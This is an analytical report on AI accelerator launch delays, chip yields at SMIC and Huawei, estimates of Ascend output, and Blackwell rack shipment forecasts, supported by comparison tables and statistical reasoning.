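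OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, took nine months from design to tape-out, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI described this as "from design to production", but "production" here means only that the design had gone to the factory. OpenAI had chips running at full speed in the lab in June, so tape-out was probably no later than April. If volume production follows tape-out by the typical 12 to 18 months, it would begin between spring and autumn 2027. OpenAI could still keep its promise to start deployment by the end of 2026, but probably with few chips. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom had announced a deployment by early December.

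OpenAI avoided the processor problem that probably held up Nvidia's DGX H100. It chose AMD's Turin server processor to run beside its chip, according to Kovar, and Turin was already in wide use.

### Slips that never become public

A company that sells chips has to tell customers when they will arrive, and it may also have to tell investors. The Next Platform doubted the Helios report partly because keeping quiet about such a delay would have broken US securities rules if AMD had known of it when it reported its results in early February. A cloud company that builds a chip only for itself has no outside customers to warn, and a late chip may make little difference to its total profits. The company can buy more Nvidia GPUs in the meantime and announce its own chip when it works.

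In 2022, Meta tested its own chip for running AI models, abandoned it, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Reuters revealed the cancellation in April 2023, a month before Meta announced its first MTIA chip. Without that report, MTIA would have appeared to be Meta's first attempt at an AI chip.

The public record therefore makes delays to internal chips look less common than they are. Suppose companies start ten such chips, five fall seriously behind, and reporters find out about two. The rate of serious delays would appear to be 20% when it is really 50%. Leaks can also exaggerate the problem, because reporters are more likely to write about a chip in trouble than one on schedule, and nobody may have expected to meet the leaked internal target. Braga's six-month delay against an internal target can't be compared directly with a delay measured against a public date, since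 Nvidia and AMD presumably miss internal targets too.

Amazon and Google would probably find it harder than Microsoft or Meta to hide a serious delay, because they rent their chips to outside customers. Anthropic, for example, plans its own computing around both Trainium and TPUs. Suppliers' results can also reveal a delay. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and a stall in a large programme may reduce that figure before the cloud company mentions the problem.

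## 2023 to 2026: low yield at Chinese chipmakers

At Nvidia and AMD, low yield mostly affects a product's first months. It has lasted much longer at SMIC, the Shanghai foundry that makes AI chips for Huawei and a smaller designer, Cambricon. In June 2024 the Korean newspaper ChosunBiz put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 20% after more than half a year of mass production, according to TrendForce. Cambricon's main chip reportedly had the same yield in 2025, about a year after it entered volume production.

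Huawei still shipped hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, largely because it had stored dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US export controls stop Chinese companies from using foreign factories such as TSMC's for advanced AI chips, so they have to use factories in China. Export controls also keep SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of most advanced chips. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for EUV.

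The lines on a 7-nanometre chip's densest layers are too close together for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. SMIC therefore divides the pattern between several masks and prints them one after another, a technique called multipatterning. Each pattern has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. Each extra exposure also requires more etching and cleaning, during which particles can land on the wafer. SMIC can't remove these steps, though it can make each one more reliable with practice. If every added step ruined 0.5% of dies, for example, 40 of them would ruin 18%.

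Multipatterning can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which was used to make Nvidia's A100, didn't use EUV either. SMIC also has trouble keeping its machines running. According to the ChosunBiz report, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, this was due to a shortage of spare parts and engineers, and to foreign suppliers' reluctance to service machines in China. In November 2024 a source told Fortune (2024) that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines still had poor yield and reliability.

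Both problems are likely to persist. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030, and printing denser chips with DUV takes more patterning. SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) describes a teardown that found N+3 to be denser than its predecessor but still in the 7-nanometre class.

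SemiAnalysis examined the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone chip, and judged SMIC's yield to be good. This can be consistent with the less favourable reports about Ascend because phone chips are much smaller. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a later Kirin chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, the negative binomial formula with a = 3 gives a yield of only 24% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size Epoch AI reports for the Ascend 910C's dies.

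### What the published yields count

ChosunBiz's 20% figure is ambiguous. Tom's Hardware found that automatic translations differed on whether four in five chips were unusable or only had defects. If they only had defects, Huawei could sell many of the chips with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware thought this more likely, because making the chips would be financially unreasonable if only 20% were usable.

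The cost argument is weak, since Huawei seems to have accepted losses. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, and that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60%.

The same wafers could be reported as yielding 20% or 40%, depending on whether the figure counts only perfect dies or all usable ones. If 20% of 665 square millimetre dies are perfect, the implied defect density is 0.32 per square centimetre. If Huawei can switch off faulty cores in half of each die's area, so that only defects in the other half are fatal, 40% of the dies are usable. The *Financial Times* presumably used one definition for both of its figures, so it probably described a real improvement.

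Yield also depends on which models Huawei is willing to sell, because a die that fails the specification for one model may pass for another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least four models of the 910B. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis reports that only a fraction of Ascend 950 dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. The rest have defects, are too slow or use too much power. Huawei sorts both the dies and the memory into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only its compute dies.

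Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, that about 75% of 910Cs survived the later step of packaging, according to a summary on SemiWiki. Each 910C joins two dies, so at that rate 1,000 good dies would make 500 packages, of which about 375 would work.

Bloomberg reported a 20% yield on Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690, which TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* interprets as one usable chip in five. The 590 had been in volume production since the third quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce. But Epoch AI didn't expect the 690 to enter large-scale production until the second half of 2026, so any 2025 yield figure for it must have come from early runs.

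| Chip | Source and date | Reported yield | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | ChosunBiz, June 2024 | About 20% | Either perfect or usable chips |
| Huawei's latest AI chips | *Financial Times*, February 2025 | Nearly 40%, up from 20% | Not stated |
| Ascend 910C | CSIS, March 2025 | About 75% | Packages that survive assembly |
| Siyuan 590 and 690 | Bloomberg, 2025 | 20% | Usable chips |

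If the 40% yield that the *Financial Times* reported is the share of 665-square-millimetre SMIC dies with no defects, SMIC had about 0.16 defects per square centimetre. That is close to the 0.13 that Feng and Ma give for TSMC's early 7-nanometre production. But a teardown later found TSMC dies in the 910C. If the 40% includes some of those dies, SMIC's own yield was probably lower.

### The 910C's reported delay

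In 2024 Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to tape out the 910C that September and introduce 5-nanometre AI chips in 2025. Huawei released the 910C, but its next generation, the Ascend 950, still uses a 7-nanometre-class process.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 50,000 910Cs in 2024, while the *Financial Times* reported none. In 2025, PhoneArena's *Huawei delays production of its next AI accelerator* reported that Huawei had postponed mass production to the end of the year for technical reasons. The report relied on a single post by a leaker.

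Other estimates make it unlikely that mass production started only at the end of 2025. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put that year's output of 910Cs at 653,000, and Bloomberg put it at about 300,000. The leaker may have been describing 910Cs with SMIC dies, and Huawei may have been using TSMC dies in the meantime. Bloomberg reported, however, that Huawei had struggled to get Ascends to customers for much of 2025 because of sanctions, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. But the original production date also came from unofficial reports, so there is no public promise against which to measure a delay.

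### The Ascend 950 kept its dates

In September 2025, Huawei promised the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth. The 950PR is designed to process users' prompts, and the 950DT has faster memory for writing replies. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI.

On 1 December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese news site iFeng (2026) identified the hardware as the 950DT, which means the chip was in use within its promised quarter.

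DeepSeek's figures cover two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds. The system had already processed and stored most of that input, so the short wait doesn't reflect the chip's speed alone. Each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The chips work under real load, but DeepSeek didn't disclose how many it used, and even a small cluster of carefully selected chips could produce the same response times.

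Huawei seems to have made the 950 easier to manufacture. Epoch AI reports that the chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of 665, probably to improve yield at SMIC. At a defect density where 40% of the larger dies work, 56% of the smaller ones would, so each wafer would provide about 40% more working silicon. But the smaller dies give each chip less computing power, and the 950DT has about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

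In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to the Russian publisher Open Systems (2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, which makes the earlier date more plausible.

### Stored dies and memory

Huawei bought TSMC dies through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. The dies fit both the 910B, which uses one, and the 910C.

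These stocks were so large that little can be inferred about SMIC's yield from Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If about 50,000 of the 2024 chips and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, the finished products contained about 2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.7 million. A stock of 2.9 million could have covered that even if SMIC had made no working dies. If the stock was 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about 700,000.

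SMIC supplied some dies, since Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that the TSMC dies would last up to nine more months. But the number SMIC supplied can't be determined from shipments alone, and its yield could have doubled or halved without changing shipments.

Chinese companies stockpiled memory too. The US announced new controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies had a total stock of 13 million stacks from all suppliers, including 7 million that Samsung sent between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the total stock was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

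By 2025 memory probably limited production more than yield did. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei could equip with HBM. SMIC can make up for poor yield by using more wafers. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so making a million good dies a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month at a 20% yield and 2,600 at 40%. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. But the extra wafers are expensive, and SMIC could otherwise use them for phone chips, which have better yields.

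When stocks run out, shipments can fall even while yield improves, so falling shipments do not necessarily mean that yield is getting worse.

### Estimates of Huawei's annual output

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reported. Outside estimates were much higher, with the investment research firm Bernstein expecting 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and 910C. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so the closest substitute is press reports of its plans.

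| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No figure | At most 200,000 | No figure |
| *Financial Times*, on Huawei's plans | 200,000 | 400,000 | No figure |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 | No figure |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | No figure | About 1 million dies | Up to 1.6 million dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM |
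| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg's figures, which SemiWiki also reports, are die counts. If 300,000 910Cs used 600,000 of the million dies in 2025, the other 400,000 could go into single-die 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips, which matches Bernstein's figure.

The Commerce Department's figure looks far too low as an estimate of total shipments. Epoch AI suggests that it may count only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain, which would exclude those with TSMC dies or Korean memory. But Kessler didn't state that limit in the published quotation. He was also answering lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, so he had some reason to favour a low number. Patel and colleagues, who rejected the figure, were arguing for stricter memory controls.

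The 2025 plan reported by the *Financial Times* also looks too low by about half. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 is close to Epoch AI's later estimate, but Epoch AI relied heavily on their work, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 has been less accurate. They expected output to fall as foreign HBM ran out, with enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. Half of these are 950PRs, which Epoch AI believes use slower memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory but judged it unsuitable for leading AI models. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Chinese HBM supply has held up better. Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will go into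 about 240,000 chips, although these are 950DTs, which need fewer stacks each than 910Cs.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned 1.6 million dies for 2026, which also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Each of those chips has two compute dies, so the total would require 3 million dies. Either Huawei greatly exceeded the reported plan or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

Cambricon's output is easier to check because the company publishes it. Bloomberg expected about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Cambricon's annual report lists 127,673 chips of all kinds produced, about 10% fewer. Its reported target for 2026 is 500,000. To reach it, Cambricon would need almost four times as many wafers from SMIC if yield stays at 20%, or about twice as many if yield reaches 40%. Tom's Hardware noted that SMIC would have to take that capacity from other important customers, and that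 Cambricon would still need enough HBM.

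## How often new generations arrive late

Since 2009, makers have shipped the first units of most data-centre accelerators by the date they first announced. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, arrived in its promised quarter despite SMIC's poor yields. But about a third of the generations counted below took at least one quarter longer to reach volume.

### Twenty announced generations

The count covers only generations of data-centre accelerators that have since arrived or been cancelled, and whose makers gave a public date at least three months before the end of the promised period. This excludes Nvidia's A100, which was already shipping when Nvidia announced it; Microsoft's Maia 200, which had no public date; and Nvidia's DGX H100, which is a complete server. The list isn't exhaustive and omits Nvidia's P100 and H200, for example.

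The slip is the number of quarters from the last promised quarter to the quarter of volume shipment. Makers rarely say when a product will reach volume, so most of the promised dates below refer to availability. Many forecasts expect volume by that date, although this is stricter than what the maker promised. For Blackwell, the table uses the date Huang gave for the ramp, and for Knights Hill, the year it was due to power the Aurora supercomputer. The table converts Nvidia's financial quarters to the nearest calendar quarter.

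| Generation | First date | Volume shipment | Slip (quarters) | Shortfall | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Fermi C2050 | Q2 2010 | Q2 2010 | 0 | Fewer cores | Process |
| Nvidia V100 | Q4 2017 | Q4 2017 | 0 | None | None |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 2021 | Q3 2022 to Q2 2023 | 3 to 6 | Late and slower | Process, package |
| Nvidia H100 | Q3 2022 | Q4 2022 | 1 | Late | Memory |
| AMD MI300X | Q4 2023 | Q4 2023 | 0 | None | Package |
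| Meta's second MTIA | 2024 | Q2 2024 | 0 | None known | Not scored |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 1 | Few buyers | None |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 1 | Late and scarce | Package, rack |
| Google Trillium | 2024 | Q4 2024 | 0 | None known | Not scored |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | Q4 2024 | 0 | None known | Not scored |
| AMD MI325X | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | 2 | Late, less memory | None |
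| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | Q2 2025 | 0 | Missing features | None |
| AMD MI350 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | 0 | None | None |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | Q4 2025 | 0 | None known | Not scored |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Late 2025 | Q1 2026 | 1 | Scarce at first | Not scored |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Q1 2026 | Q1 2026 | 0 | Many chips below target | Process, memory |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | Q3 2026 | 0 | Slower memory and links | Memory |
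| AMD MI455X (Helios) | 2026 | Q3 2026 | 0 | Missing feature, slow rack output | Process, package, memory, rack |
| Intel Knights Hill | 2018 | Never | Cancelled | Cancelled | Process |
| Intel Falcon Shores | 2024 | Never | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not scored |

Of the 18 generations that arrived, six (33%) reached volume at least one quarter after the promised period. The median delay was zero across all 18 and one quarter among the six late ones. The mean across all 18 was between 0.5 and 0.7 quarters, and Ponte Vecchio accounted for a third to a half of that.

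Intel cancelled the other two. Counting them as failures raises the share to 8 of 20, or 40%. Intel also cancelled Rialto Bridge, which would be a third cancellation if it counts as a separate generation.

Several rows depend on judgement. Intel launched Gaudi 3 six days before its promised quarter ended, so the chip probably did not reach a tenth of Intel's accelerator revenue until the next quarter. Amazon told investors to expect larger Trainium3 volumes in early 2026. If both chips reached volume on time, the number of slips falls to four (22%). The Ascend 950, by contrast, was in mass production in its promised quarter, but Huawei does not publish quarterly shipment figures, and AMD does not publish unit sales for Helios. If both products were late, the number rises to eight (44%).

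Trainium2's share of units is more safely above a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 of these chips in 2024, along with 200,000 to 1 million older ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. Even if Amazon received only 150,000 Trainium2s and a million older chips, Trainium2 would make up 13% of units.

### Changing the milestone or the makers

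If the milestone is first shipment, Ponte Vecchio is the only one of the 18 that slipped by a quarter or more. The H100 missed its date by a month at most. Blackwell met the date Nvidia gave in March 2024, but it would also count as at least a quarter late if measured against Huang's timetable from May.

The next comparison excludes Intel and Meta because it covers only the companies Epoch AI treats as the largest designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

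| Launches counted | Late to volume | Late to first shipment |
|---|---|---|
| All that arrived | 6 of 18 (33%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| All, with cancellations as late | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Five largest makers | 4 of 15 (27%) | 0 of 15 |

The median slip is zero in every case. The choice of milestone matters more than the choice of makers, because makers often launch a product in the last weeks of the promised period and build up output afterwards.

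Leaving out the smaller makers also relies on hindsight. Intel was one of the world's largest chipmakers when it announced Knights Hill in 2014, so a forecaster then would have had no reason to exclude it. Its accelerator business is small today partly because its products arrived late or never shipped.

Eighteen launches are too few to establish a precise rate. Six or more slips would occur about 13% of the time if the true chance of a slip were 20%, and six or fewer would occur about 12% of the time if it were 50%. The record is therefore consistent with almost any rate between 20% and 50%. The real uncertainty is wider, because this calculation treats the launches as independent, and many of them shared a foundry, a packaging process or a memory supplier.

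Adding a few cases can also change the share of generations that arrived late. The table omits Nvidia's Kepler and Maxwell generations, whose first cards were for gaming. Each arrived in the quarter after the year Huang had promised, so including them would raise the share from 33% to 40%.

### Chip projects in general run late more often

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group have surveyed chip engineers since 2007. Their results look much worse than the record of accelerator launches.

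| Edition | Projects behind schedule | First silicon worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 67% | About 30% |
| 2022 | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | Most | 5% |

Siemens noted in 2012 that the share of projects behind schedule had barely changed in five years, although chips had become much more complex. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) gives the 2022 figures and the long-run average of about 30% for first silicon. The 2024 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The summary in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that most projects are behind schedule but gives no percentage.

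The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The table covers only custom chips, so 5% is only about 16 people. Participants reported when their project was completed relative to its original schedule and how many versions of the chip their team needed before production.

According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the survey has kept the wording of these recurring questions but changed how it recruits participants. Until 2022 it recruited from industry lists, including members of the Verification Academy, a training site for chip engineers. From 2024 it used an outside provider that screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA therefore advises caution in comparing exact figures from before and after the change. The fall in first-silicon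 success from 24% to 14% is one such comparison.

It is unclear how the 2024 participants were found. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from several industry lists that excluded Siemens' own customer list, which conflicts with the later account. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers. In 2026, the share of missing answers was below 5% for most questions and about 10% at worst.

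The fall from 14% to 5% is the cleanest recent comparison because both editions used the newer recruitment method. Sampling error alone probably can't explain the fall, but a change in who answered might explain part of it. The 2026 edition had particularly many respondents who work on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which also makes it more relevant to accelerators than earlier editions. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the earlier fall in 2024.

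The surveys and the launch record can both be right because they measure delay against different schedules. The engineers compare a project with its original internal schedule, so a delay of two weeks can count as late. A maker usually announces a public date after some early delays have happened, and it can add spare time. If three quarters of projects run late internally but only a third of launches are late to volume, many internal delays don't cause a missed public date.

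Respins fit the same explanation, because most design teams budget time for them. The surveys also mostly cover an earlier stage of the work. Siemens reported that logic errors were the leading cause of respins in 2022, whereas manufacturing and packaging problems delayed Ponte Vecchio and Blackwell.

### Was Rubin the fastest ramp?

A generation that arrives on time does not necessarily ramp quickly. In November 2026 Kerravala described Rubin's ramp as the fastest in Nvidia's history, as Kress had predicted in August. It was the fastest measured by revenue, but not by Rubin's share of Nvidia's sales.

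| Generation | First large quarter | Revenue | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | To January 2023 | Over $1.1 billion | Over 30% |
| Blackwell | To January 2025 | $11 billion | 31% |
| Blackwell Ultra | To July 2025 | About $14 billion | About 32% |
| Rubin | To October 2026 | $20 billion | 19% |

The Rubin figures come from Shilov and Nvidia. The H100 figures are rough minimums based on Nvidia's computing revenue, which averaged $2.8 billion a quarter in that financial year. Epoch AI attributes about 20% of sales to versions for China. Since the H100 was outselling the A100 by January 2023, it must have supplied more than half of the remaining sales. The Blackwell Ultra share uses average data-centre revenue for the first three quarters of that financial year.

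Rubin could set a record in dollars because Nvidia's data-centre revenue had tripled between Blackwell's first large quarter and Rubin's. If Rubin had matched Blackwell's 31% share of that revenue, it would have brought in about $33 billion.

Even the record in dollars depends on whether Blackwell Ultra, an upgrade rather than a completely new design, counts as a new generation. Kress's "tens of billions" for Blackwell Ultra, taken literally, would at least match Rubin's $20 billion, although Epoch AI's lower estimate leaves Rubin ahead.

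A smaller share doesn't mean that Rubin's production went badly. Nvidia was selling all the Blackwells it could make, so it had little reason to stop making them while Rubin output grew. Revenue divided by price helps estimate how many new chips have been delivered, while the share shows how far the new generation has replaced the old one. Applying Blackwell's 31% to Nvidia's larger 2026 sales would have overestimated Rubin revenue by about two thirds.

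Google can replace a TPU generation even faster. Epoch AI believes that production usually switches from one TPU to the next with little overlap, whereas Nvidia and AMD make two generations side by side for several quarters. When Google began making Trillium in late 2024, production of the chip it replaced ended at about the same time. Google could do this partly because it was the main user of its own chips and didn't have to wait for many separate customers to switch. It makes training and inference chips in parallel, so a new TPU replaces only the previous chip of its type.

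### Do more changes mean more delays?

The troubled launches before 2024, such as that of Ponte Vecchio with its five processes, suggested that changing several things at once makes a delay more likely. If each new element has an independent 20% chance of delaying the product, the chance of a delay is 36% with two new elements and 59% with four.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives a further reason, arguing that the hardest failures increasingly arise where separately checked parts meet. Combining two new parts adds the risk of an untested connection to the risks of each part. Fermi's wiring and the joint between Blackwell's dies and its package both failed this way.

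To test the idea, the last column of the launch table lists which of four elements were new: the process, the package, the memory and the rack. An element counts as new if nobody was yet using it routinely in high-volume products when the maker set the launch date. Cloud companies publish less about how their chips are made, so their five chips have no score.

That leaves 13 launches. Two of the four with at least two new elements slipped by a quarter or more (Ponte Vecchio and Blackwell, but not the Ascend 950 or Helios). Three of the nine with one new element or none also slipped by that much. If new elements made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the two groups at least this large about half the time.

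The on-time launches fit the theory just as poorly, averaging 1.1 new elements compared with 1.0 for the late ones. This result depends heavily on Helios, whose four elements were all new. Without it, the average for on-time launches falls to 0.7.

Helios doesn't refute the theory either. In the example above, a product with four new elements would still have a 41% chance of being on time. A researcher would need about 120 launches in each group to distinguish reliably between a 20% and a 36% chance of delay.

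Counting only the late launches with serious manufacturing trouble would make the pattern look stronger, but choosing cases after seeing the results does that for almost any theory. Ponte Vecchio and Blackwell are the clearest cases of such trouble, and each had two new elements. Gaudi 3, by contrast, slipped only because Intel launched it at the end of a quarter.

Makers also plan around risk, which can hide its effect on delays. A company that knows it is changing many things may announce a vaguer date, start earlier or prepare a substitute. For Helios, AMD promised no date more specific than 2026 and chose memory that didn't need to run faster than the industry standard. The number of changes may therefore add to the risk even though it doesn't predict which products miss their public dates. A fair test would need the makers' internal schedules.

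### Vague dates and selective reporting

The length of the promised window separates late launches from punctual ones better than the number of changes does. Nine of the 18 launches had a window of about a quarter or less, counting "late 2025" for Trainium3 and Huang's ramp date for Blackwell, and five of them slipped by a quarter or more. The other nine had windows of at least half a year, and only one of them, Ponte Vecchio, slipped.

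| Promised period | Launches | Late to volume |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Half a year or more | 9 | 1 (11%) |

If the width made no difference, there would be only about a 7% chance of the narrow dates accounting for at least five of the six slips. This suggests that width matters, but the sample is small, and adding Kepler and Maxwell would weaken the pattern because both missed year-long periods.

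Wide date ranges probably hide delays. A product planned for early July can be almost six months late and still meet a promise of "the second half". The products with wide date ranges may have run just as late against internal plans as the others.

Late announcements also hide delays. Google tends to announce TPUs as they enter production. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v5e was already in meaningful volume several months before its public preview in August 2023, so the public would not have seen any earlier delay to that chip.

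This may explain why the cloud companies' chips look so reliable. Only one of the five in the table was late to volume, and none was late to first shipment. Yet Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first-silicon success has fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud companies. Harry Foster, the survey's author, gives no separate figure for them and was promoting Siemens' testing tools. Google and Amazon also have more experience than most newcomers. Still, it would be surprising if the cloud companies had far fewer delays than Nvidia and AMD.

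Counting press reports, by contrast, would exaggerate the rate of delays, because delays attract more attention than punctual launches. Reports of a Blackwell delay in 2024 were correct, but the doubts about Rubin's launch date in 2026 proved wrong.

SemiAnalysis criticised a similar problem in a widely repeated claim that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The underlying data probably covered mainly large, publicly announced projects, many of them by inexperienced developers, and these were the most likely to slip. Starting from makers' announced dates reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a list is more likely to omit old products that arrived quietly than well-known late ones such as Ponte Vecchio.

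## Shipment forecasts compared with what shipped

An accelerator generation can reach volume on time and still ship far fewer units than analysts expected. In late 2024, some analysts expected server makers to ship 50,000 to 80,000 GB200 NVL72 racks in 2025. The latest estimate for that year is about 27,300, even including GB300 racks. Yet several forecasts of Nvidia's revenue over the same two years were too low.

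### Blackwell racks in 2025

In January 2025, unnamed analysts told the trade paper DigiTimes that they now expected only 25,000 to 35,000 Blackwell racks to ship that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. At about the same time, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast from 30,000–35,000 to 20,000–25,000, according to a machine-translated report on SemiWiki. In December, the bank put the year's combined total for GB200 and GB300 racks at 27,300, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025).

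| Forecast for 2025 | Racks | Midpoint compared with 27,300 | Reason given for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiTimes' analysts, before January 2025 | 50,000 to 80,000 | 138% too high | |
| DigiTimes' analysts, January 2025 | 25,000 to 35,000 | 10% too high | None |
| Morgan Stanley, before its early 2025 cut | 30,000 to 35,000 | 19% too high | |
| Morgan Stanley, early 2025 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 18% too low | Mainly demand |
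| Morgan Stanley, before its December 2025 cut | 28,000 | 3% too high | |

These errors are approximate because 27,300 is an estimate that Morgan Stanley made before the year was over. The early forecasts also covered only the GB200, while the 27,300 includes GB300s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 37% of the Blackwells sold through October 2025 were the newer B300. If between a third and a half of the year's racks were GB300s, only about 14,000 to 18,000 were GB200s, which is below the 20,000 upper limit of Morgan Stanley's pessimistic case. The combined total is probably the fairer test, since server makers built both racks on the same production lines.

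The analysts were roughly right about how many racks the industry could eventually build each month, and most of their original error was in expecting that rate far too early. Morgan Stanley estimated that server makers built about 5,500 racks in November 2025, 29% more than in October. A full year at November's rate would produce 66,000 racks, almost exactly the middle of the first range.

If December's output matched November's, the two months accounted for 40% of the year's racks. A two-month delay to the whole ramp would have pushed all of those racks into 2026.

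The reason the forecasts fell in early 2025 is less clear. DigiTimes' analysts didn't give one. Tom's Hardware suggested several, mostly about demand: customers might not want to rewrite software for Nvidia's Arm-based processors, might lack the power and cooling, or might be waiting for the GB300. Morgan Stanley blamed slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending, although it also named networking and power as bottlenecks.

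Other analysts blamed supply problems. In December 2024, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* warned that the difficulty of the rack's fast links and cooling could push shipments into the second and third quarters of 2025. Shortly before Nvidia's February results, KeyBanc analyst John Vinh wrote that manufacturing constraints were limiting rack shipments, according to Wccftech's *Here is what Wall Street analysts are forecasting about NVIDIA's GB200*.

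The supply explanation fits later events better. Server makers quickly increased output after fixing the racks' faults, and they had no trouble finding buyers. Morgan Stanley had cut its forecast from one that was 19% too high to one that was 18% too low, perhaps because it treated a temporary production problem as a lasting loss of orders.

### Three ways to count shipments

Nvidia rarely says how many GPUs it has sold, so analysts have to estimate unit sales from rack shipments, TSMC's package output, or Nvidia's reported revenue.

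Each month, Morgan Stanley adds up rack shipments from the large server makers Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron. Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) put the total at about 2,500 in June 2025 and 2,000 in July. This method comes closest to measuring what customers receive, but it leaves out other server makers and all the GPUs in ordinary servers. Nvidia gave a figure of about 1,000 racks a week in May and again in August, which is about 4,300 a month. Other manufacturers may account for some of the difference, and the switch to the GB300 may have reduced output in July. Nvidia may also have counted racks at an earlier stage.

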